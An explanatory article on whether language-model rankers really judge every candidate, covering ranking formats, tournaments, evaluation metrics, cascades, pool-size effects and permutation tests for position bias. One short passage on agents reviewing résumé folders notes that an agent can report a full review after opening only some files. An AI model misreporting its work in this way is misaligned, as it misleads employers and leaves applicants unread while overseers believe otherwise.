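# Whether ranking models judge every candidate when they produce a shortlist

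## How a ranking model turns a list of candidates into a shortlist

Suppose an employer has 200 résumés for one opening and asks a language model for the best five. The model returns five names in order, with a sentence about each. All five people could do the job, and the sentences match their résumés. This doesn't by itself show that the model judged all 200 candidates. A model that took in only forty of the résumés could return an answer of the same form, and if qualified applicants were common, its five names would look about as good.

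A ranker is any model or procedure that takes a request, called a query, and a set of candidates, and returns the candidates in order of fit. The candidates can be documents, products, résumés or files, and the shortlist is the top k of the N candidates. Search engines usually rank in two stages. A fast system first selects perhaps a hundred documents from millions, and a slower, better ranker then reorders them. In research, the first system is often BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. The first system's order is called the first-stage order, and many ranking programs fall back on it when the model gives no usable answer.

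Since about 2023, researchers have used general-purpose language models as the slower ranker, often with no extra training. Most published measurements come from this setup and use 100 text passages per query.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

In pointwise ranking the prompt holds the query and one candidate. N candidates take N calls, so each of the 200 résumés gets a call and a score of its own. In a common version, which Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues describe in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), the model answers Yes or No to the question of relevance, and the program turns the probability of that answer into a score:

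s = 1 + p(Yes) if the answer is Yes, and s = 1 − p(No) if the answer is No.

A Yes with probability 0.9 scores 1.9, and a No with probability 0.6 scores 0.4. Because each score comes from a separate call, the scores may not be comparable. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, point out that sorting by such scores only works if 0.9 for one candidate means the same as 0.9 for another, and that some commercial interfaces do not release the probabilities. A program can instead prompt the model for a plain mark. The security researcher Caleb Gross (2025), in *Sift or Get Off the PoC*, tried that on software functions and found the marks inconsistent even with a clear rubric.

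Qin and colleagues proposed pairwise ranking as the easier task. The model is given two candidates and picks the better one. Because the answer can depend on which text comes first, the program submits each pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers agree, the winner gets a point, and if they conflict, each candidate gets half a point. A candidate's score is its total over all opponents, and candidates with equal totals keep their first-stage order. Ranking N candidates this way takes N(N − 1) calls, or 39,800 for the résumés. Other versions need fewer calls. They use the model as the comparator in a standard sorting procedure such as heapsort, or work up the list from the bottom, swapping neighbours whenever the model picks the lower one. If the judgements are sound, one pass moves the best candidate to the top, and K passes put the top K in order.

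Setwise ranking, a method by Zhuang and colleagues that *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) summarises, shows the model a small group of candidates and asks only for the best one. A sorting procedure then combines the answers. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used groups of three and needed an average of 123.1 calls to find the top 10 of 100 candidates with heapsort, and 447.7 with bubblesort. When they instead put the whole remaining pool into every prompt, they could find the top 10 in ten calls. They could order all 100 in 50 calls by asking for the worst candidate as well as the best each time. Fewer calls can still use more tokens, the word fragments that models process. The 50 calls used about 255,000 tokens per query, while heapsort's 123 smaller calls used 68,500 but found only the top 10.

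Listwise ranking numbers every candidate in the prompt and asks the model for the numbers in order, so the output is a string like 2 > 3 > 1. If all the candidates fit in the prompt, one call is enough. But the model can make mistakes in the string. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), which introduced the widely used listwise method RankGPT, reports that over 97 queries, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 left out 280 passages, gpt-3.5-turbo 153 and GPT-4 one. The program added the missing passages to the end in their original order, so the final list was complete even when the model's output wasn't. These are old models, but Gross later ran into the same problem whenever he gave a model a long list of functions.

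| Format | One prompt holds | The model returns | Calls for N candidates | Top 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one candidate | a yes or no, or a mark | N | 100 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | two | the better one | N(N − 1) | 9,900 |
| Pairwise, K walks up the list | two | the better one | about 2KN | about 1,900 |
| Setwise, groups of three | three | the best one | depends on the sorting procedure | 123 or 448 |
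| Setwise, whole pool | all that remain | the best, or best and worst | K for the top K | 10 |
| Listwise, window of 20 in steps of 10 | 20 | an order of the 20 | N/10 − 1 | 9 |
| Listwise, single prompt | all | an order of all | 1 | 1 |

### The sliding window

A hundred passages were too many for one prompt in 2023, so RankGPT ranks them in overlapping windows, starting from the end of the list. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first orders the passages in places 81 to 100, which puts the best ten of them in places 81 to 90. The next window covers places 71 to 90, so the model compares those ten with ten new passages, and again only the top ten move on to the next window. The last window covers places 1 to 20. By arithmetic this takes nine calls, although the published cost table gives ten. Ranking 200 résumés this way would take nineteen.

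Every passage enters at least one prompt, but some have to do well in more windows than others. A passage that starts in place 95 has to finish in the upper half of nine windows in a row to reach the top ten, while one that starts in place 5 has to do so only once. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* that even if every window is ordered correctly, one pass guarantees only the top ten. The order of places 11 to 100 may be wrong, though they look like part of the same ranking.

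Liu and colleagues also tried putting all 100 passages in a single prompt. Without special training, the models mostly did worse this way than with windows. On one standard test set, GPT-4o's nDCG (a quality score out of 100, explained below) fell from 74.8 to 73.9, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.2 to 53.5. Mistral 7B scored 45.3, below the 50.6 of the BM25 order it started from. But a Mistral model fine-tuned on the task ranked better from the full list than from windows. So a model given all the candidates at once may not make use of them.

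### The tournament

A tournament splits the candidates into groups, and the model picks the best few from each to advance. In *TourRank* (2024), by Chen, Sun and colleagues, the program gives each group a similar mix of documents from the top and bottom of the first-stage ranking, then shuffles each group before the model reads it. A document earns a point each time it advances. The program runs several tournaments and ranks the documents by total points, which reduces the effect of chance in any single draw.

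Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, ran a single tournament per query and published the counts at each stage. The task is to find a paper from another field whose method could solve a stated research problem. Each of the 1,300 problems comes with 151 candidate papers, of which one is right and 150 look relevant but aren't useful. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked the candidates using only their titles and abstracts.

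1. The program shuffles the 151 papers and splits them into eight groups of 18 or 19. The model picks five from each group, which leaves 40.
2. The 40 form two groups of 20. The model again picks five from each, which leaves ten finalists.
3. Each finalist gets a call of its own and a score from 0 to 10. If several share the top score, one more call orders them.

That takes 8 + 2 + 10 calls plus an occasional tie-break, an average of 20.2, and costs about seven cents a query. Scoring every paper individually would have taken 151 calls.

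Ten papers receive a score and 141 do not. For the 111 eliminated in the first round, the model's only verdict is that it did not name them among five. The prompt asked for notes only on the promising papers, and the two selection rounds ran with the model's reasoning effort set low. The final list places these 111 papers last, behind the 30 eliminated in the second round.

The tournament eliminated the right paper before it was scored in 242 of 1,300 problems (19%), 108 in the first round and 134 in the second. Careful scoring at the end could not recover those papers. The tournament still placed the right paper in the top ten for 81% of problems, compared with 26% for the best of the eleven search systems that Jung and colleagues tested on the same candidates.

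Gross's program, SiftRank, gives each candidate more chances. It shuffles the whole set, has the model order it in batches of about ten, and repeats this with fresh shuffles up to 50 times. Each candidate's score is its average place across batches. The candidates above a natural break in the scores then go through the same procedure again. In his demonstration, SiftRank picked out the function that repaired a security hole from 2,197 changed functions, in 99 seconds and for 82 cents. This is only one case, but the design has a clear advantage over a single knockout, in which one bad answer removes a candidate for good.

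### When the model opens the files itself

In all of these formats, a program chooses what goes into each prompt. It loops over the candidates, so every candidate's text reaches the model at least once, barring a bug or a length limit. An employer using an agent might instead give a model access to a folder of 200 résumés, along with tools to list, search and open files, and ask for a report on the best five. The model, rather than a program, then chooses which files to open, how much of each to display, and when to stop reading. It may open all 200, or search for a keyword and open only the dozen files that contain it.

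The number of calls is no longer determined by N, and the report's form doesn't depend on how many files the agent opened, so the agent can describe a full review after a partial one. Only the log of its tool calls records what it displayed.

### What the usual measures count

Researchers evaluate rankers on test queries for which someone has already marked the good candidates. Suppose three of the 200 résumés, A, B and C, are marked as good. The ranker's top five are X, A, Y, B and Z, in that order, and C ranks around 60th.

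A query counts as 1 toward the hit rate if at least one good candidate made the shortlist, as happened here. Recall at k is the share of the good candidates that appear in the top k, here 2/3 at k = 5. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first good candidate, here 1/2. Researchers average each measure over all the queries in a test set.

The fourth measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives credit for every good candidate but less of it further down. A good candidate in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the program divides the sum by the largest sum possible. The example list earns

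1/log₂3 + 1/log₂5 = 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062.

A perfect list, with A, B and C in the first three places, would score 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The actual list scored 1.062, so its nDCG at 5 is 1.062/2.131, or about 0.50. If relevance is graded, a gain that increases with the grade replaces the 1 in each numerator.

All four measures depend only on where the known good résumés landed. They would stay the same if X, Y and Z were replaced with any three of the other 194 unmarked résumés and everything below fifth place were shuffled. They would also be the same if the program had returned the first five files in the folder without reading them, and A and B had happened to be the second and fourth.

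Over many queries that sort of luck averages out, so a high mean is meaningful evidence. In the test by Jung and colleagues, a random order would place the right paper in the top ten for about 7% of problems. The tournament did so for 81% with shuffled candidates, so the model was clearly responding to what the abstracts contained. The 81% does not measure how many of the other 150 abstracts the model weighed on a given problem. It also includes one accidental success. For 17 problems, the program could not parse one of the model's selections, and only five finalists received scores. In one of these, the right paper was eliminated in the second round but still came eighth because the places below the finalists had to be filled, and recall at 10 counted it as found.

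The employer with a single pile of résumés is worse off, since nobody has marked the good ones and there is nothing to compute.

### Three ways to miss a candidate

The simplest failure is that the model never reads the candidate, for instance because an agent did not open the file or a program cut a long document to fit the prompt. Part of a candidate can also go unread, as when Jung and colleagues' ranker had access only to the abstracts.

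A model can also read a candidate without this affecting the result. The reading had no effect if the candidate would have had the same place with different text. When a listwise model leaves a passage out of its answer, the passage's text was in the prompt, but the program's default decides its place. A subtler case occurs in one of the variants that Li and colleagues tested, which builds the ranking from the bottom by removing the worst candidate each time. When two candidates remain, the program orders them by their first-stage score to avoid another model call. Those two are the top of the list, so the one with the higher BM25 score takes first place.

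Alternatively, the model may have read the candidate's text and used it in the ranking, but relied on the wrong feature. For example, it may have favoured résumés that repeat the wording of the advertisement when the employer asked for experience running a warehouse.

Each of the three cases needs different evidence. A log can show that a file never reached the model. To find out whether a file that did reach it affected the ranking, a tester has to change the text and rank again. A ranker that relies on the wrong feature would still pass this test, because its output responds to the text, so the tester also has to vary that feature and the real qualification separately.

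The first round of the tournament eliminated 108 right papers, although their abstracts were in the prompts. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the model judged them. It may have passed over them, or preferred five others that merely sounded closer to the problem. It may also have judged them on exactly the stated criterion and been wrong.

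## When a ranker may leave candidates unscored

A ranker can leave candidates unscored and still produce a good shortlist. Every model call uses compute, and nobody needs a careful assessment of the 200th-best applicant. Some procedures ignore most of a collection and still return a provably correct shortlist. Others lack that guarantee, but skipping candidates usually doesn't harm their results.

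### What faithful scoring requires

Write xᵢ for the content of candidate i, and f(xᵢ) for the score that this content deserves under the stated criterion. The correct shortlist is the k candidates with the highest f. A ranker scores faithfully if at least one of these conditions holds for every candidate i:

1. The candidate's place in the output depends on xᵢ, by way of f(xᵢ).
2. The ranker has a valid upper bound on f(xᵢ), and at least k other candidates score as high as that bound or higher.

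The first condition concerns what would happen if file i had different content and all the other candidates stayed the same. A weak résumé in 180th place meets it if an outstanding résumé in the same file would have ranked higher, even if small changes of wording would not affect the ranking. The words "by way of f" exclude a ranker that responds to the wrong features of the text. Under the second condition, the candidate could at best tie for the last place on the shortlist, so its exact score doesn't matter.

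An adversary argument shows that a ranker can guarantee a correct shortlist only if its output depends on every candidate that might belong there. Suppose the output is the same whatever candidate i contains, and the available information doesn't rule out that i is excellent. An adversary can then construct two lists that differ only in i, which is worse than all the other candidates in the first list and better than all of them in the second. A correct shortlist would leave i out in the first case and put it on top in the second. The ranker gives the same output for both, so it is wrong on at least one.

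Choosing at random doesn't help. Because the ranker ignores xᵢ, it includes candidate i with the same probability p on both lists. It errs on the first list with probability at least p and on the second with probability at least 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to at least 1, so the ranker fails on one of the lists at least half the time.

This claim concerns the worst case and does not establish how often such lists occur. If almost none of the applicants are good, a ranker can ignore most of them and rarely get the shortlist wrong as a result. The argument applies equally to a ranker that opens an applicant's file but uses nothing in it to make the list.

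### Skipping with a guarantee

*Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, by Ronald Fagin, Amnon Lotem and Moni Naor, analyses the Threshold Algorithm, which skips candidates and still meets the definition. The algorithm applies when each candidate has several component scores and a database keeps a list for each component, sorted from highest score to lowest. The total score can be a sum or any other function that never falls when a component rises.

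| Place | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.9 | B 0.9 |
| 2 | B 0.8 | A 0.8 |
| 3 | C 0.5 | C 0.6 |
| 4 | D 0.3 | D 0.4 |
| 5 | E 0.2 | E 0.1 |

The algorithm reads down both lists in step. Whenever it reaches a new candidate, it looks up that candidate's score in the other list and computes the total. After each round, it adds the scores at its current position in the two lists, and this sum is the threshold.

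In the first round, the algorithm reads A and B and computes a total of 1.7 for each. The threshold is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the algorithm continues, because a candidate further down could still total 1.8. In the second round, it reads 0.8 in each list. Any candidate it hasn't yet read has at most 0.8 in each list, so the threshold falls to 1.6. A and B both total more than that, so the algorithm stops and returns them without computing a total for C, D or E.

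This holds up against the adversary because changing C would also change the lists. If C's true scores were 0.95 and 0.95, it would have been first in both lists, and the algorithm would have seen it immediately. So the output does depend on C's content through C's place in the lists, and whoever built those lists had already judged C.

Fagin, Lotem and Naor prove that the algorithm is instance optimal, which means roughly that on every input it does at most a constant factor more work than any other correct algorithm in a broad class. The factor depends on how much work a lookup takes compared with reading the next line of a list. For systems that allow no lookups, they give a variant that keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's total. They also give an approximate version, which stops sooner and guarantees only that no skipped candidate beats a returned one by more than a chosen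 factor.

Search engines use the same idea. In WAND, a method that Andrei Broder and colleagues published in 2003, the index stores the most that each word can add to any document's score. Suppose the three words of a query can add at most 3, 2 and 1 points, and the tenth-best document so far has a score of 4. A document that contains only the second and third words can score at most 3, so the engine skips scoring it. The top ten are the same as if the engine had scored every document.

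Both guarantees apply to a particular scoring formula. WAND can show that a document won't make the top ten by BM25, but a person might still find that document useful. When a language model judges fit, the ranker usually can't rule out candidates this way, because no word in a résumé has a known maximum effect on the model's judgement. Strict requirements are an exception. If the job legally requires a forklift licence and a reliable database field shows that an applicant has none, the ranker can skip the rest of the résumé.

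Correct comparisons can also limit how high a candidate can rank. If five candidates in a group are better than a sixth, the sixth can't belong in the overall top five. In the tournament that Jung and colleagues ran, five papers advanced from each group, so with perfect judgement the first round could not have eliminated any of the overall top five. It could still have eliminated a paper in the top ten, the list on which they measured recall. The model's judgement wasn't perfect, so it could have eliminated top-five papers too.

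### Cascades

A cascade, such as the usual two-stage search, is a chain of rankers in which each passes only its best candidates to a slower one. Like the Threshold Algorithm, it leaves most candidates without a full score, but the candidates it drops have only scored badly with a faster ranker. A highly relevant candidate can have a low BM25 score. For example, an applicant who "ran a distribution centre" may share no words with an advertisement for a warehouse manager.

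How much a cascade loses depends on how closely the first-stage score follows the real criterion. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on a hard criterion. The study asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped their projects or could have done so. The test is to find those papers among about 190,000 computer science papers, given only the research question. The first stage used Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns texts into vectors, and ranked papers by how close their vectors were to the question's. Across 894 questions, the top 100 results for each question captured 70% of the 4,845 papers that the researchers had credited. A second-stage ranker given only those results would never score the other 30%, about 1,450 papers.

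The papers that the researchers considered and rejected were at least as similar to the questions as the ones they credited, whether similarity was measured by shared words or by meaning. If similarity doesn't separate the two groups, a low similarity score can't prove that a paper is useless.

### Reading 50 of 200

When a ranker isn't guaranteed to judge every candidate, the shortlist may show little sign of it. Suppose a ranker reads a random 50 of the employer's 200 résumés, judges those 50 perfectly, and returns the best five of them.

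Put all 200 applicants in their true order and mark the 50 whose résumés the ranker read. The marks split the 150 unread applicants into 51 gaps, counting the ones before the first mark and after the last. By symmetry each gap holds 150/51 applicants on average. The ranker's jth choice comes after j gaps and j − 1 other marks, so its expected true rank is

j + j × 150/51 = j × 201/51,

which gives 3.9, 7.9, 11.8, 15.8 and 19.7 for the five names. That is a good shortlist by most standards. If 40 of the 200 applicants would do the job well, all five names come from those 40 in about 99% of runs.

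The shortlist is a poor list of the five best applicants. Each of the true top five has a one in four chance of being among the 50, so the shortlist misses the best applicant 75% of the time and contains 1.25 of the top five on average. It contains none of them in 23% of runs and all five in only about one run in 1,200.

| Résumés read, of 200 | Average true rank of first choice | Average true rank of fifth choice | True top five found, on average | Chance of finding all five |
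|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 1.25 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 150 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.75 | 23% |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

An employer who only needs five competent people may reasonably be happy with the first row, but an employer who was promised the best five would not be, nor would the best of the 200 applicants if their application went unread.

The same gap appears in retrieval tests when relevant items are plentiful. *The 99% Success Paradox* describes a test on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from twenty discussion groups, in which each query has over 500 relevant items on average. The hit rate reached 100% when the number of retrieved items rose from 10 to 100. That score is hardly evidence that the system judged the messages, because if about one message in twenty is relevant, a random hundred contains at least one relevant message with probability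 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Most rankers that stop early don't choose candidates at random, and when the order is informative, partial reading misses much less than the table suggests. The first-stage ranking's top hundred of Kim and colleagues' 190,000 papers held 70% of the credited ones, while a random hundred would have held about 0.05%. But random reading gives every applicant the same one in four chance of being read. If a ranker always reads only the first 50 in a keyword ranking, the other 150 have no chance, even if the search is repeated.

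### Whether scoring more candidates helps

The calculation assumed that the ranker scores candidates without error, in which case scoring more of them can only improve the shortlist. Real rankers make mistakes, and each extra candidate they score is another chance to overrate one.

Suppose one of N candidates is right, and each of the others has an independent 1% chance of getting a higher score by mistake. The right candidate then comes first with probability 0.99^(N − 1), which is 91% for 10 candidates, 37% for 100, and 14% for 200.

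A larger pool is also more likely to contain the right candidate. In an invented example, the right candidate is in the first-stage top 10 50% of the time and in the top 100 80% of the time. Scoring 10 candidates then puts it first in 0.5 × 0.91 = 46% of cases, while scoring 100 puts it first in 0.8 × 0.37 = 30%. If the scorer's error rate is cut to 0.1%, those figures become 50% for 10 candidates and 72% for 100. Whether scoring more candidates helps can therefore depend on the scorer's error rate.

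Noisy scores don't have to make a shortlist worse as a ranker scores more candidates. A ranker that accounted for the unreliability of its scores could require stronger evidence to promote a candidate the first stage placed 190th than one it placed third. Extra candidates would then do no harm on average, because the ranker would promote them only when the evidence was strong enough. Many rerankers discard the first-stage score, and stopping at 20 candidates is a crude way to keep some of the information it contains.

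In 2024 it was still surprising that scoring more documents could make results worse. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested rerankers on progressively more documents, up to the whole collection. Most were cross-encoders, models that read a query and one document together and return a score. Given strong first-stage rankings, the best rerankers improved results at first, but the benefit gradually shrank as they scored more documents, and beyond a certain point the results got worse. According to the abstract of the paper's first version, the rerankers often gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query. The revised abstract of July 2025 omits that statement but still reports the decline.

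### The evidence from 2026

Later work on small scoring models finds the same decline in some settings, and in one case traces it to overrated candidates. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) studies systems that save an answer and reuse it when someone asks an equivalent question. A reranker picks the stored question that matches best. Cross-encoders that scored each stored question separately did best with a pool of two and got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a false match with a high score. One model fell from 0.435 to 0.337 on the paper's quality measure, while the best model fell only from 0.447 to 0.422. A cache may be especially sensitive to this, since a single false match can give the user a wrong answer.

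In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026), Huo, Ganguly and colleagues reranked the results of 1,000 web search queries to different depths, down to 1,000 passages, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the passages. For some queries the top ten kept improving as the ranker went deeper, while for others it levelled off early or got worse, sometimes falling below the first-stage ranking. If one could pick the best depth for every query, quality would rise by more than 7% with a fifth of the reranking. When SPLADE, a stronger first-stage system than BM25, supplied the candidates to the reranker Mono-T5, the best depth averaged only about 20.

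Some of the 7% gain may be luck, because Huo and colleagues define the best depth as the one with the highest score, and a depth chosen that way afterwards can't do worse than a depth of 1,000. The effect of depth also depends on the ranker. With MonoELECTRA in place of Mono-T5, results from SPLADE mostly leveled off as depth increased and did not fall.

The better the first stage, the better a reranker must be to improve on it. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), which covers a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, reports large gains from language-model reranking when the first stage was weak. A weaker reranker lowered the average of a strong first stage by 1.2 points. On questions from the programming site LeetCode, every language model tested made the results of the strong first-stage systems worse.

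A decline can also have a cause other than overrated candidates. RubricRanker, an 8-billion-parameter model by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, reads all the retrieved documents in one prompt and picks a useful subset. Answers based on its selections generally improved as the pool grew from 10 documents, then levelled off or declined beyond 30 on one test set and 40 on another. The paper suggests that the prompt had become too long for the model to rank well. RubricRanker had also been trained only on pools of 10 to 40 documents, so a pool of 50 was outside its training range. If the long prompt caused the decline, some documents may have had little influence on the selection, and the problem would be incomplete judgement of the pool rather than overrated candidates.

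Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects of a larger pool. They had language models rerank the first-stage top 20, 40, 80 and 160 papers for 100 of their questions, 50 broad and 50 about a particular subfield. They then repeated the test after swapping in any credited papers that the pool lacked, so that every credited paper was present at every size and only the number of other papers grew. The table gives the share of credited papers in the final top five for the broad questions.

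| Pool size | Claude Fable 5.1, ordinary pool | Claude Fable 5.1, missing papers added | GPT-4.1, ordinary pool | GPT-4.1, missing papers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

With the missing papers added, both models found fewer of the credited papers as the pool grew. Any imperfect ranker would show some decline, and a random order would have dropped much further, from 5/20 = 0.25 to 5/160 = 0.03. In the ordinary pools, the larger ones also included credited papers that the smaller ones lacked. For Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model tested, this gain outweighed the loss from added competition, and its result rose from 0.31 to 0.37. For GPT-4.1, a much older model, the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. The simple model predicts this difference between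 a better and a worse scorer.

The procedure changed along with the pool size. The models ranked 20 papers in a single call, but for larger pools they ranked batches of 20, and only four papers advanced from each batch. Claude Fable's largest drop, from 0.60 to 0.51, occurs where batching begins, so elimination may account for part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 may also have seen many of the finished projects in training. Its steady rise in the ordinary pools is harder to discount, since the switch to batches should have worked against it.

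Other recent tests found that larger pools did no harm, or did harm only in some cases. *RidgeRank* (2026) ranks images of document pages by combining the reranker's score with the first-stage score. With one underlying model, its nDCG at 5 rose from 63.7 with 5 candidates to 70.2 with 100. With another, it rose from 65.2 with 5 candidates to 71.1 with 20, and was still 70.5 with 100. This fits the idea that keeping the first-stage score protects against overrated candidates, although the comparison wasn't designed to test it. In *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), drawing candidates from five retrieval sources instead of two made no significant difference. *Public Profile Matters* (2026), on recommending citations, reports that adding candidates kept improving results on smaller datasets, while on larger ones results peaked at around 300 candidates and then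 fell.

A ranker can have a good statistical reason to stop early, especially if its scorer is weak and the first-stage order is strong, but this doesn't limit how well the unscored candidates could have scored. The cutoff also has to suit the particular query. Huo and colleagues tested eleven standard methods that use the first-stage results to predict how many passages to rerank. Most had to rerank more than 700 of the 1,000 passages on average to do as well as reranking all of them, and the best needed 511. Their own predictor needed 331, but it requires a language model to grade the first ten results beforehand. Even then, it matches full reranking only on average over many queries, and for any single query the passages below the cutoff remain unjudged.

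## Input order as a substitute for judging content

Suppose the employer keeps the 200 résumés in alphabetical order, and the model returns five names. A colleague shuffles the files and repeats the request, and three of the five names are different. The applicants are the same, so either chance or the order of the files affected the list. A permutation test shows which by having the model rank the same candidates in many input orders. The test needs no labeled answers, so the employer can run it on a single set of résumés.

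### How position enters the score

BM25 scores every document separately, so the order of the documents can't affect it. A language model that gets all the candidates in one prompt reads them as a sequence, and most current models can only look backwards. When the model processes the second résumé it can draw on the first, but it processed the first without access to the second. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, write the resulting score of candidate i as

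sᵢ = f(H, cᵢ, c₁…cᵢ₋₁, pᵢ).

H is the context all candidates share, such as the job advertisement, and cᵢ is the candidate's own text. The other two terms, the texts of all earlier candidates and the candidate's position, have no bearing on how well this candidate fits the job.

Position matters because the model has to track where words are. The usual method, RoPE, encodes the distance between two words, and one word's influence on another tends to weaken as that distance grows. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, note that this weakens the link between an advertisement at the top of a prompt and the résumés at the bottom. Résumés in their data average 1,214 tokens, so the last of 15 begins about 17,000 tokens after the advertisement.

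Training can add to the problem because passage rankers often learn from lists that a search engine has already sorted, where the relevant passages tend to come first. A model can then do well in training by favouring early passages. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on lists in their original order. Its nDCG averaged 50.2 over ten test sets when the passages were in search order and 40.3 when they were shuffled. The same base model, trained on lists that put each passage in many different positions, averaged 51.9 in either case.

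The direction of the bias varies. The passage rankers in that study favoured early candidates, but the models in two studies described below favoured late ones. One was a recommendation study in which a small model ranked films, and the other was a hiring audit of four much larger models. An employer therefore can't correct for the bias without measuring it first.

### The permutation test

1. Fix the query, the criterion, the model and the set of K candidates.
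2. Rank one fixed order several times. Any differences between these rankings are due to chance.
3. Draw M random orders of the candidates. Assign the labels (A, B, C or 1, 2, 3) at random as well, because models can prefer some labels to others.
4. Rank each order and record every candidate's place in the input and in the output.
5. Compare the rankings. If they differ more than those in step 2, the order affects the result.

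*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) defines four measures for the last step. A ranker that copies its input shows how they work. Given three candidates in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, it returns the same three orders.

The first three measures use q(i, j), the share of runs in which i ranks above j. Here q(A, B) and q(B, C) are both 2/3, and q(A, C) is 1/3.

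Pairwise preference instability, or PPI, captures how far the verdict on a pair depends on where the two candidates stood. The tester divides the input into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and computes q separately for each combination of regions. The instability of a pair is the largest of these values minus the smallest:

PPI(i, j) = max q(i, j | regions) − min q(i, j | regions).

The ranker's PPI is the average of the pair scores over all pairs. The copying ranker always puts A above B when A comes first in the input and never when B does, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible value.

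Global preference inconsistency, or GPI, compares all the runs with the single ranking that fits them best. For each pair, the tester takes the share of runs that contradict this ranking, and then averages over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In the example no ranking fits better than ABC. A third of the runs contradict it on A and B, a third on B and C, and two thirds on A and C, which gives

GPI = (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.44.

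The value can't exceed 0.5, because a ranking that contradicted more than half of the verdicts would fit worse than its own reverse. With 25 candidates there are too many rankings to try them all, so Bito and colleagues sort the candidates by their pairwise wins, then swap pairs until no swap improves the fit.

The third measure, output consistency, is the average of Kendall's tau over all pairs of runs. If two rankings put d pairs of candidates in opposite order, then

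τ = 1 − 2d / (K(K − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Any two runs of the copying ranker order two of the three pairs differently, so their tau is 1 − 4/3 ≈ −0.33.

PPI values look worse than they are because twenty runs spread over nine combinations of regions leave only about two runs for each. If a pair changes order in just one of the twenty runs, for whatever reason, its PPI already averages about 0.41. PPI is therefore more useful for comparing two rankers under the same test than for describing one. All three measures come from the same pairwise verdicts, so it would be surprising if they disagreed much.

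### Exposure

The fourth measure is exposure, the probability that a candidate reaches the shortlist given its input position p:

Eₖ(p) = P(candidate is in the top k | candidate stood at position p).

Because the tester shuffles the candidates, good and bad ones are equally likely to appear at any position. If position has no effect, exposure is k/K at every position, which is 0.20 for a shortlist of five from 25 candidates.

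Suppose a tester measures 0.36 at position 1. This would fit a ranker that judges 80% of its lists properly and returns the first five candidates unread for the other 20%. A candidate at position 1 then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, and one at position 6 or later has 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. More generally, the share of lists that position decides would be

w = (E − k/K) / (1 − k/K) = (0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20.

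But the figure would also fit a ranker that judges every list and gives the first five places a modest bonus. Counting the runs that return exactly the first five candidates can distinguish this ranker from the one that sometimes skips judging. The ranker that sometimes skips judging would return exactly those five in a fifth of all runs, while the one with a modest bonus would do so rarely. A ranker that ignores position would do so in one run out of 53,130.

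One pile of résumés doesn't give enough data to estimate exposure at each position separately, because the standard error at any one position is still about 0.09 after 20 shuffles. The tester can instead count how many of the first five candidates reach the shortlist in each run. Without an order effect, this count averages 1, with a standard error of 0.18 over 20 runs. The ranker in the example would average 1.8.

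Flat exposure is weak evidence of judgement, though. A ranker that picked five names out of a hat would give every position exactly 0.20.

### High hit rates with unstable rankings

In the study that introduced the four measures, Bito and colleagues tested three small language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Each model ranked films from MovieLens or books from Amazon for a user, given the user's history. Items that the user later chose counted as relevant. A conventional recommender supplied 15, 25 or 50 candidates per list, and each model ranked every list in 20 random orders. The researchers derived each ranking from the probabilities that the model assigned to the candidate labels, so the same input always produced the same output and the results for plain prompting contain no sampling noise.

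They compared plain prompting with three methods for reducing order effects. Bootstrapping averages the rankings of three shuffles. SGS asks for the best candidate, removes it, shuffles the rest and asks again. STELLA uses a table of the model's position bias to correct its choices. The results for Llama on lists of 25 films were:

| Method | Hit rate at 5 | PPI | GPI | Kendall's tau | Model calls per list |
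|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 | 1 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 | 3 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 | up to 10, after calibration |
| SGS | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 | 25 |

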